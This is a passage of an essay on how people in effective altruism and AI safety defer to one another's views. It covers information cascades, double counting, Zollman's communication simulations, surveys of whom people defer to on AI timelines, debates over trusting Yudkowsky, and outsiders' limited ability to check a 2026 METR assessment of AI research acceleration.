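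Laboratory experiments have produced cascades with real people. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, drew balls from one of two urns without revealing which. Participants took turns privately seeing a draw and then guessing aloud which urn it came from, and were paid for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses agreed strongly enough that it made sense to follow them regardless of one's own draw. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added versions with majority rule and with rewards for conforming, and also observed substantial cascades. Outside the laboratory, the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites evidence that patients turn down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

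A cascade is much easier to correct than Bill's kind of error, because the people in it know how little evidence it rests on. After ten adoptions in a row, the eleventh person still puts the odds that adopting is right at only about 3 to 1. If that person treated every choice as a new signal, as Bill does, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1. In the original model, one piece of public news weaker than a single private signal can be enough to make people consult their own information again, whereas it would barely change the odds for people who reason like Bill. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that with signals right 75% of the time, 81% of queues of a thousand people end up in the right cascade. An average of one public signal per queue raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

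They also point out that conformity enforced by punishing deviants becomes harder to overturn as more people conform, while a cascade stays as easy to overturn as it was at the start. That makes belief as a condition of membership the hardest of Cotton-Barratt's four problems to correct. Members who only copied a conclusion will drop it when they learn how little evidence supported it, but those who would lose friends or a job by dropping it have a reason to keep quiet.

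The model only partly fits a community like EA. People in the queue eventually settle on the right answer when they can see one another's signals as well as their choices, and the EA Forum exists so that people can publish their reasons. The model fits better where members see only the conclusion, such as where a respected colleague donates or which job a friend takes.

### Dividing the work of believing

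In one of the most popular comments on *Deferring*, Emrik argued that deferring to people who know better than you is fairly harmless if nobody defers to you in turn. Emrik therefore wanted a community to have experts who are safe to defer to. These experts concentrate on arguments and observations, and are very reluctant to adjust their views towards what others believe, even other experts. Decision-makers, such as donors, should defer readily, while explorers, who look for new ideas, should defer less. Emrik claimed only to be an explorer, and warned readers that this meant being "not safe to defer to".

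The case for the expert role is that a survey of ten experts is worth much less if they have all read one another's estimates. The cascade model supports this. If Bob is a little overconfident and follows his own signal whenever it conflicts with Ann's choice, he does no worse on average than if he tossed a coin, and Carol can infer his signal from his choice. This raises the queue's chance of ending up right from 75% to about 81%. But experts don't have to hold less accurate beliefs for the sake of the survey, because they can report an independent impression and act on their all-things-considered view. Emrik's stricter rule makes sense if people are bad at keeping the two apart, which is probably true of anyone who has spent years among colleagues with firm opinions. The rule can't help if people became experts on a subject because they already believed it was important, which Emrik thought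 likely for experts on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

Emrik also worried that if people trust others more for agreeing with them and less for disagreeing, the group can converge too early or split into camps. Emrik suggested judging people by their reasoning and sincerity instead of their conclusions, but admitted to making exceptions for ideas that seemed hopeless.

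More surprisingly, Emrik proposed that researchers communicate less. Under "community bubbliness", they would talk a lot within small groups but not much between them, so that one way of thinking doesn't crowd out the others before they have developed. This slows research down, and Emrik thought the right balance might depend on how soon you expect transformative AI.

The idea draws on simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He begins with four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think best, so only the last two try the new one, and work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new. The new treatment is better, but there is a 16% chance that both researchers get mildly discouraging results. If they do, and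 all four hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now favor the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard her colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to 56%, and she would have run another experiment.

Zollman then simulated small groups with different patterns of communication, 10,000 times each. In one pattern, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, everyone saw all the results. The ring found the better treatment more often, but the fully connected group was much faster when it succeeded. Other researchers call the advantage of sparse communication the Zollman effect.

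Sparse communication helps only under rather special conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran them with success rates of up to 70% for the better treatment, groups of up to 100, and up to 6,000 trials per researcher in each round. Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two options were nearly equal. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down. In one version of their abstract, they call decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". In the simulations of changing networks in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), groups reached the wrong consensus only in isolated cases, all on harder problems with everyone connected to everyone.

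Emrik thought that simulations might understate the effect, because hearing about an established approach can stop people from imagining a different one. A small field with scarce data and several similarly promising research directions may well meet the conditions too. But Zollman's simulated researchers share experimental results, not opinions. None of them defers or counts anything twice, so the simulations give little reason to think that less communication would fix those problems. His four researchers fail because they all abandon the new treatment at once. One researcher who kept testing it regardless would have prevented that, and the others could still have heard every result.

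Emrik still thought EA's way of forming beliefs was "surprisingly healthy". The movement is already divided into bubbles by geography and friendship. Junior members gain status by deferring to people above them, while senior members gain it by standing out. And because views mostly pass from senior members to junior ones, people seldom hear their own opinions repeated back to them and take this as confirmation. Cotton-Barratt agreed that EA was doing pretty well compared with most communities, but thought it was still short of ideal, and good enough to deserve "perfectionist attention".

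The argument about loops is weaker than it looks, because double-counting and cascades can both happen when views travel in only one direction. Jemima's claim passes from her to Mark to Mary to Bill, and Bill still counts it three times. Emrik's picture only works if the people at the top formed their views separately. Cotton-Barratt had described a reason to doubt this: senior people like to find that others share their views, which rewards anyone hoping to join them for agreeing.

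### Remedies

Cotton-Barratt suggests three arrangements that he feels relatively better about. In one, the whole group openly defers to a single source, such as an expert report or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen and the prices serve as probabilities. This prevents double counting, because everyone knows to count a hundred people quoting the same report as one source. It also speeds up corrections, since only one source has to change. But if the source is wrong, everyone will be wrong together. In the cascade model, publishing a signal only slightly better than each person's own does the same damage as having a better-informed Ann go first, so the source needs to be considerably better than its readers.

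He also likes it when somebody investigates a topic and shortens the chain. The student in the earlier example might read the researcher's report or write to the researcher. This restores bandwidth and may add a second independent opinion. His third suggestion is that events state their working assumptions as a condition of entry. A workshop in 2022 might announce that it would discuss how to prepare for a nuclear war in 2025, and people who thought such a war unlikely could attend without pretending otherwise. The group can then work from a shared premise without making membership depend on believing it.

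The essay ends with five practices for the community:

- People should defer, or ask others to defer, deliberately and not by accident.
- They should know whether they are deferring because someone knows better or because of an agreement.
- They should discuss the principles of when to defer.
- Those whom others might defer to should take much of the responsibility for discouraging it where it is inappropriate.
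- People should be open about deferring, above all with the person they are deferring to.

The last two matter most for the problems of a whole group. Mary can correct her own arithmetic only if Mark tells her where he got the idea. Jemima is better placed than either of them because she can mention that she is generalising from her own name. But she may not know that anyone is relying on her, so Cotton-Barratt wants people to tell her.

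In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen turns this advice into habits of speech. The most useful is to name your source. If Mark and Mary both say "Jemima told me", Bill knows to count her evidence only once. Naming the source also helps people limit the spread of bad information. A friend can't do much with your claim that a drug causes brain bleeds, but if you name the study, the friend may be able to tell you that its analysis was wrong. Benson-Tilsen thinks people neglect this partly because it takes effort and partly because they want to sound smart.

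He also asks people who have moved towards others' opinions to give the probability they held before doing so. Mark could say, "I was at 20% on my own, and I'm at 43% now that I've heard Jemima." In the terms of the cascade model, this lets everyone see the private signals that choices conceal. A number is better than a vague answer, which can hide a person's signal as much as copying someone else's choice does. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues give people a third option halfway between adopting and rejecting, with a penalty that grows steeply with the size of the error. If signals are right 70% of the time, Ann picks the middle option whatever her signal, so Bob learns nothing from her choice.

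Benson-Tilsen suggests a reply he calls "take me to your leader" for people who have nothing of their own to add. Some communities expect people to answer an objection or change their minds, which pushes those who are deferring to invent reasons. They could instead say that they trust Carol on the subject, and that anyone who wants to persuade them should show that Carol is wrong. This would be better than the answer that frustrated Michael Plant, because his listeners could have told him they would change their minds if he convinced GiveWell. The reply works only if GiveWell is willing to debate him. Benson-Tilsen therefore wants to apply the norm of debate more strictly to people whom others defer to, though he recognizes that this is awkward if they never asked for the role.

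All these habits depend on people noticing that they are deferring. Benson-Tilsen, who says he uses his own tools only "a bit", has watched many newcomers at AI risk workshops ask one established expert after another what is important and what they should work on. He tried to make them see that they were collecting a consensus to defer to, but he never worked out how to do it.

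## How people in EA and AI safety borrow their views on AI risk

*Deferring* gives the example of a person who finds AI risk absurd but looks into it because many smart people take it seriously. This person borrows very little, since they rely on other people's opinions only to choose what to read. It still matters how many of those smart people looked into the subject independently, which a newcomer can't easily tell.

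### Ten people

Sam Clarke suspected that people were adopting one another's AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some transformative level of ability. In October 2022, Clarke argued that few of the people who quoted a date had worked it out themselves, and that they seldom explained where it came from. Their listeners would then treat each date as an independent impression, even if everything the community knew about timelines came from the same ten or so people.

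Clarke feared that this double counting would make people too sure of their dates and too slow to revise them. Hearing the same view repeatedly could also convince the community that the question was mostly settled. People who talk mostly to each other might converge on a date for no good reason, although Clarke saw some benefit in having different groups plan for different dates. People who never discuss how they defer have no occasion to check whether their approach makes sense.

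A commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, once tried to trace a chain of deferral back to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people told Gaensbauer that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, and said they believed this because a lot of smart people they trusted did. Gaensbauer asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so deferring led people to the right answer. But they may all have been repeating one person's opinion, and almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning behind it.

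Emrik described a kind of deferring that is harder to notice. Someone you respect tells you that AI is some number of years away and gives technical reasons. You think the reasons persuaded you, but you are really using them as an excuse to trust the person. The reasons are also selective, since the person may not know or mention the counterarguments. Clarke admitted to having deferred in this way a lot.

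Clarke's post linked to a survey that asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. Clarke (2023) reported the answers of 91 EA Forum and LessWrong users in *Deference on AI timelines*. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the subject. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four at least about twice as often as anyone lower down.

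The five most popular people represent about three lines of argument. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so a respondent who named all three could wrongly feel that they had consulted three independent forecasters. Yudkowsky shared a group with MIRI, the research institute he founded, and Kokotajlo had a group to himself.

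This fits Clarke's suspicion, but the survey is weak evidence. Anyone could answer it, and it didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name. The popularity of "myself" seems to count against Clarke's view that few people formed their own views. But respondents had no common standard for how much checking makes a borrowed view your own, and Clarke suspected that people like to say they have their own view. A commenter, jtm, thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, because people don't want to admit to themselves that they have no view. Clarke also guessed that some of the less popular figures deferred to the popular ones, so there may have been more deferring than the answers showed. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, noted that the research group Epoch had given less weight to Cotra, and more to the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety.

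The answers are also four years old, and Cotra's position has changed. Around the end of 2024, she wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, and to engineers like him at Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study risks from AI. She thought they understood the most important arguments about as well as she did and had much more experience with the latest systems, which she still didn't use regularly in her work. That is a good reason to defer, but it means that someone who kept quoting "Ajeya's timelines" in 2025 was partly quoting Greenblatt. If they also read Greenblatt, they could easily count his view twice.

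### How far to trust Yudkowsky

In 2022, Yudkowsky began to say publicly that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the risk this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He worried most about newcomers, who know the famous names but may not know how much other researchers disagree. If they overestimated the danger, they might neglect other risks, suffer needless anxiety, and make the community look like a cult.

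Garfinkel's case rests on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having a key insight and writing an AI that could improve its own code without much computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and huge amounts of both have since been central to AI progress.

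Garfinkel admitted to cherry-picking the examples, and expected a fuller list to give a better impression of Yudkowsky. The examples are good evidence that Yudkowsky makes confident mistakes, and that he tends to err towards expecting sudden and dramatic change. But because they were cherry-picked, they can't show that he makes more confident mistakes than other people who have thought about AI risk, and Garfinkel's conclusion needs a comparison of that kind.

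Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that other people's records look cleaner because they have made few big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that deferring is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. He rated Yudkowsky above almost anyone on that, partly because the community had moved so far towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. You can therefore let Yudkowsky influence what you think about without adopting his probabilities. Ngo added that grantmakers in a field as uncertain as AI safety would seldom change a decision because someone's probability was double what it should be.

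That works for a researcher choosing what to read, but less well for someone dividing up money. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity. This work achieves its aim only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If AI has a 50% chance of doing so, the work keeps half its value, and at 99.99% it keeps one part in 10,000. Even an error of the size Ngo had in mind can matter. If Yudkowsky says 90% and the truth is 45%, the work keeps 55% of its value instead of 10%. Shah had only heard the 99.99% figure secondhand, and became less sure of it when someone else doubted it.

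Ngo answered that a funder shouldn't put one person's probability into a calculation built on somebody else's assumptions. He suggested giving each worldview a share of the budget and asking what its supporters would spend the money on. Shah thought this reasonable, but said that someone still has to set the shares, and that cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget. Garfinkel's question about how much to trust Yudkowsky therefore remains. The funder also needs more communication with each worldview's supporters, because a detailed plan is harder to borrow than a probability.

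Ngo also thought that judging people by their stated probabilities favours those who already defer. Someone who reports an independent impression will look more extreme than someone who reports a view that leans towards everyone else's. If the community trusts the second person more, it ends up deferring to someone who is deferring to others. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, for example, Luke Muehlhauser, a longtime Open Philanthropy grantmaker, says his own view since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose almost all power. His all-things-considered view is more agnostic. If he reported only his own view, he would look like an ally of Yudkowsky rather than a moderate.

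After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel conceded that the post hadn't properly supported its conclusion, because it never weighed Yudkowsky's bad predictions against his long experience and early insights. Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a strong bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He also maintained that being early doesn't make someone reliable, since people can be early because they are overconfident. For example, the first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of COVID-19 seriously is not necessarily the best judge of it now.

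Clarke's survey a few months later suggests that Yudkowsky had less influence than Cotra on timelines, though it didn't ask about the size of the risk. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) complained about the influence of Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it and EA, particularly in Oxford, had bad timelines and bad estimates of the danger, and that these beliefs controlled funding. He posted this as a belief he wanted others to check. If he is right, people who wanted grants had a reason to share those beliefs, or appear to, regardless of whose judgment they trusted most.

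### Believers and critics

A newcomer who doesn't want to rely on one person might ask what experts on AI risk think as a group. But as Emrik had noted, many of them probably became experts because they already believed in the risk. Emrik compared them to philosophers of religion. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. Studying the arguments may persuade people that God exists, but believers are probably also keener to study them. The odds of being a theist were about 12 times as high among the specialists as among all respondents. If theists were 12 times as likely as other philosophers to choose the specialism, that would explain the whole difference, even if nobody changed their mind.

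If the same is true of AI risk, which Garfinkel also thought possible, the experts may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone changing their mind after investigating is better evidence. Karnofsky, for example, was publicly rather dismissive of AI risk, but later took it seriously and wrote about why he had been dismissive.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, described a related problem he called "anti-deference". People in AI safety may reject critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker or the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus because they contradict the community's view. Miller thought they might even respond to Marcus's doubts about deep learning by expecting human-level AI sooner. That would make sense only if Marcus were more likely to express such doubts when human-level AI was close than when it was far off. If he would say the same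 thing either way, his opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's forecast.

Miller thought that the community also ignored whole fields that might be relevant to timelines, including the history of technology, electrical engineering and his own field. AI has advanced quickly since 2022, so ignoring predictions that it would stall may have done little harm. That is a poor reason to keep ignoring critics on other questions, such as what happens after AI becomes very capable. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an August 2026 interview, still lists "dismissing dissenting experts" among common mistakes.

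### Following one strategist

Benson-Tilsen thinks unacknowledged deferring has already damaged the field's strategy. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Under Yudkowsky's influence, the field seems to have put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", Benson-Tilsen's term for convincing everyone not to build AGI. He describes this as a correlated failure, because many people made the same mistake for the same reason.

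Cotton-Barratt counts himself among them. In 2016, when people asked why he was working on decision theory, he explained how it might help researchers understand and control an AI's values. He now wishes he had first said that he was working on it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some maths. His explanation was true, but it made him sound like an independent supporter of the strategy. He thinks people could have kept deferring and avoided this failure by naming their source, which he also advises in *Tools for deferring gracefully*.

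That is probably too optimistic. Naming Yudkowsky would have shown a funder that fifty researchers with the same plan were relying on one person's judgement, but it wouldn't have made anyone start a campaign against AGI. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that the field should have been more open to approaches its members doubted or didn't know how to evaluate, which would address that problem more directly.

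Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, objected that people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied the strategic questions first and judged for themselves. Dai had thought some of Yudkowsky's choices were wrong at the time and had argued against them in writing. Yudkowsky hoped to build safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Dai thought Yudkowsky worried too little that this plan would inspire others to join the race, and doubted that a small team could win it while solving the safety problems. He suggested that Yudkowsky explained the strategic background well, but that people were wrong to trust him to choose the direction too.

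Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a career, and that he couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out. He agreed that researchers should investigate the crucial questions in their field, and had told dozens of newcomers to do so. His reply answers Dai about students, who have to take a lot on trust when choosing a first project, but it doesn't explain why so few people went back to check a few years later. Benson-Tilsen attributed the deferring partly to youth and partly to a natural wish to stay in step with one's group. Another likely reason is that strategy, like cause prioritisation, has no agreed measures of progress that would reveal a bad plan.

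### Timelines in 2026

Benson-Tilsen made the same complaint about timelines in November 2025. He wrote that most of the field's resources depended on a presumption that AGI would arrive within a decade, and that this consensus was somewhat overconfident and partly illusory. He wanted people who couldn't defend the claim in a debate to say that they believed it because everyone else seemed to.

Given the disagreement over AI timelines, Ord (2026) recommends in *Broad Timelines* that people spread their probabilities over many years. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that an equally well-informed person who disagrees is closer to the truth. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% after that. Ord is in effect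 recommending that people defer partly to many others at once, which works best if those others formed their views separately.

In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave AI about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. In a footnote, he explained that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to the view he would hold without deferring, to avoid contributing to cascades. Deferring to others makes his timelines a little longer and more spread out. He finds it hard to separate the two views completely, because he formed his own by talking to many different people.

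This makes his numbers more useful to people like Cotra who defer to him, because they are less likely to count the same opinions twice. But readers who don't know about the habit can't tell that the number isn't his all-things-considered view, and even readers who know about it can't tell how far he has adjusted the number. He could solve both problems by also giving his all-things-considered number.

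In November 2026, a single report moved many people towards shorter timelines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

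Few of those people can check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The gap was unusual, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

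In Cotton-Barratt's terms, METR had high bandwidth with Anthropic, but the public has low bandwidth with METR. This matters because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't try out a different one. More detail can disappear as the news spreads. For example, the one-sentence summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the doubling without the range.

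Outsiders can still look for signs that METR reached its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement is some reason to trust METR, though it can't replace a check by a second team with the same access.
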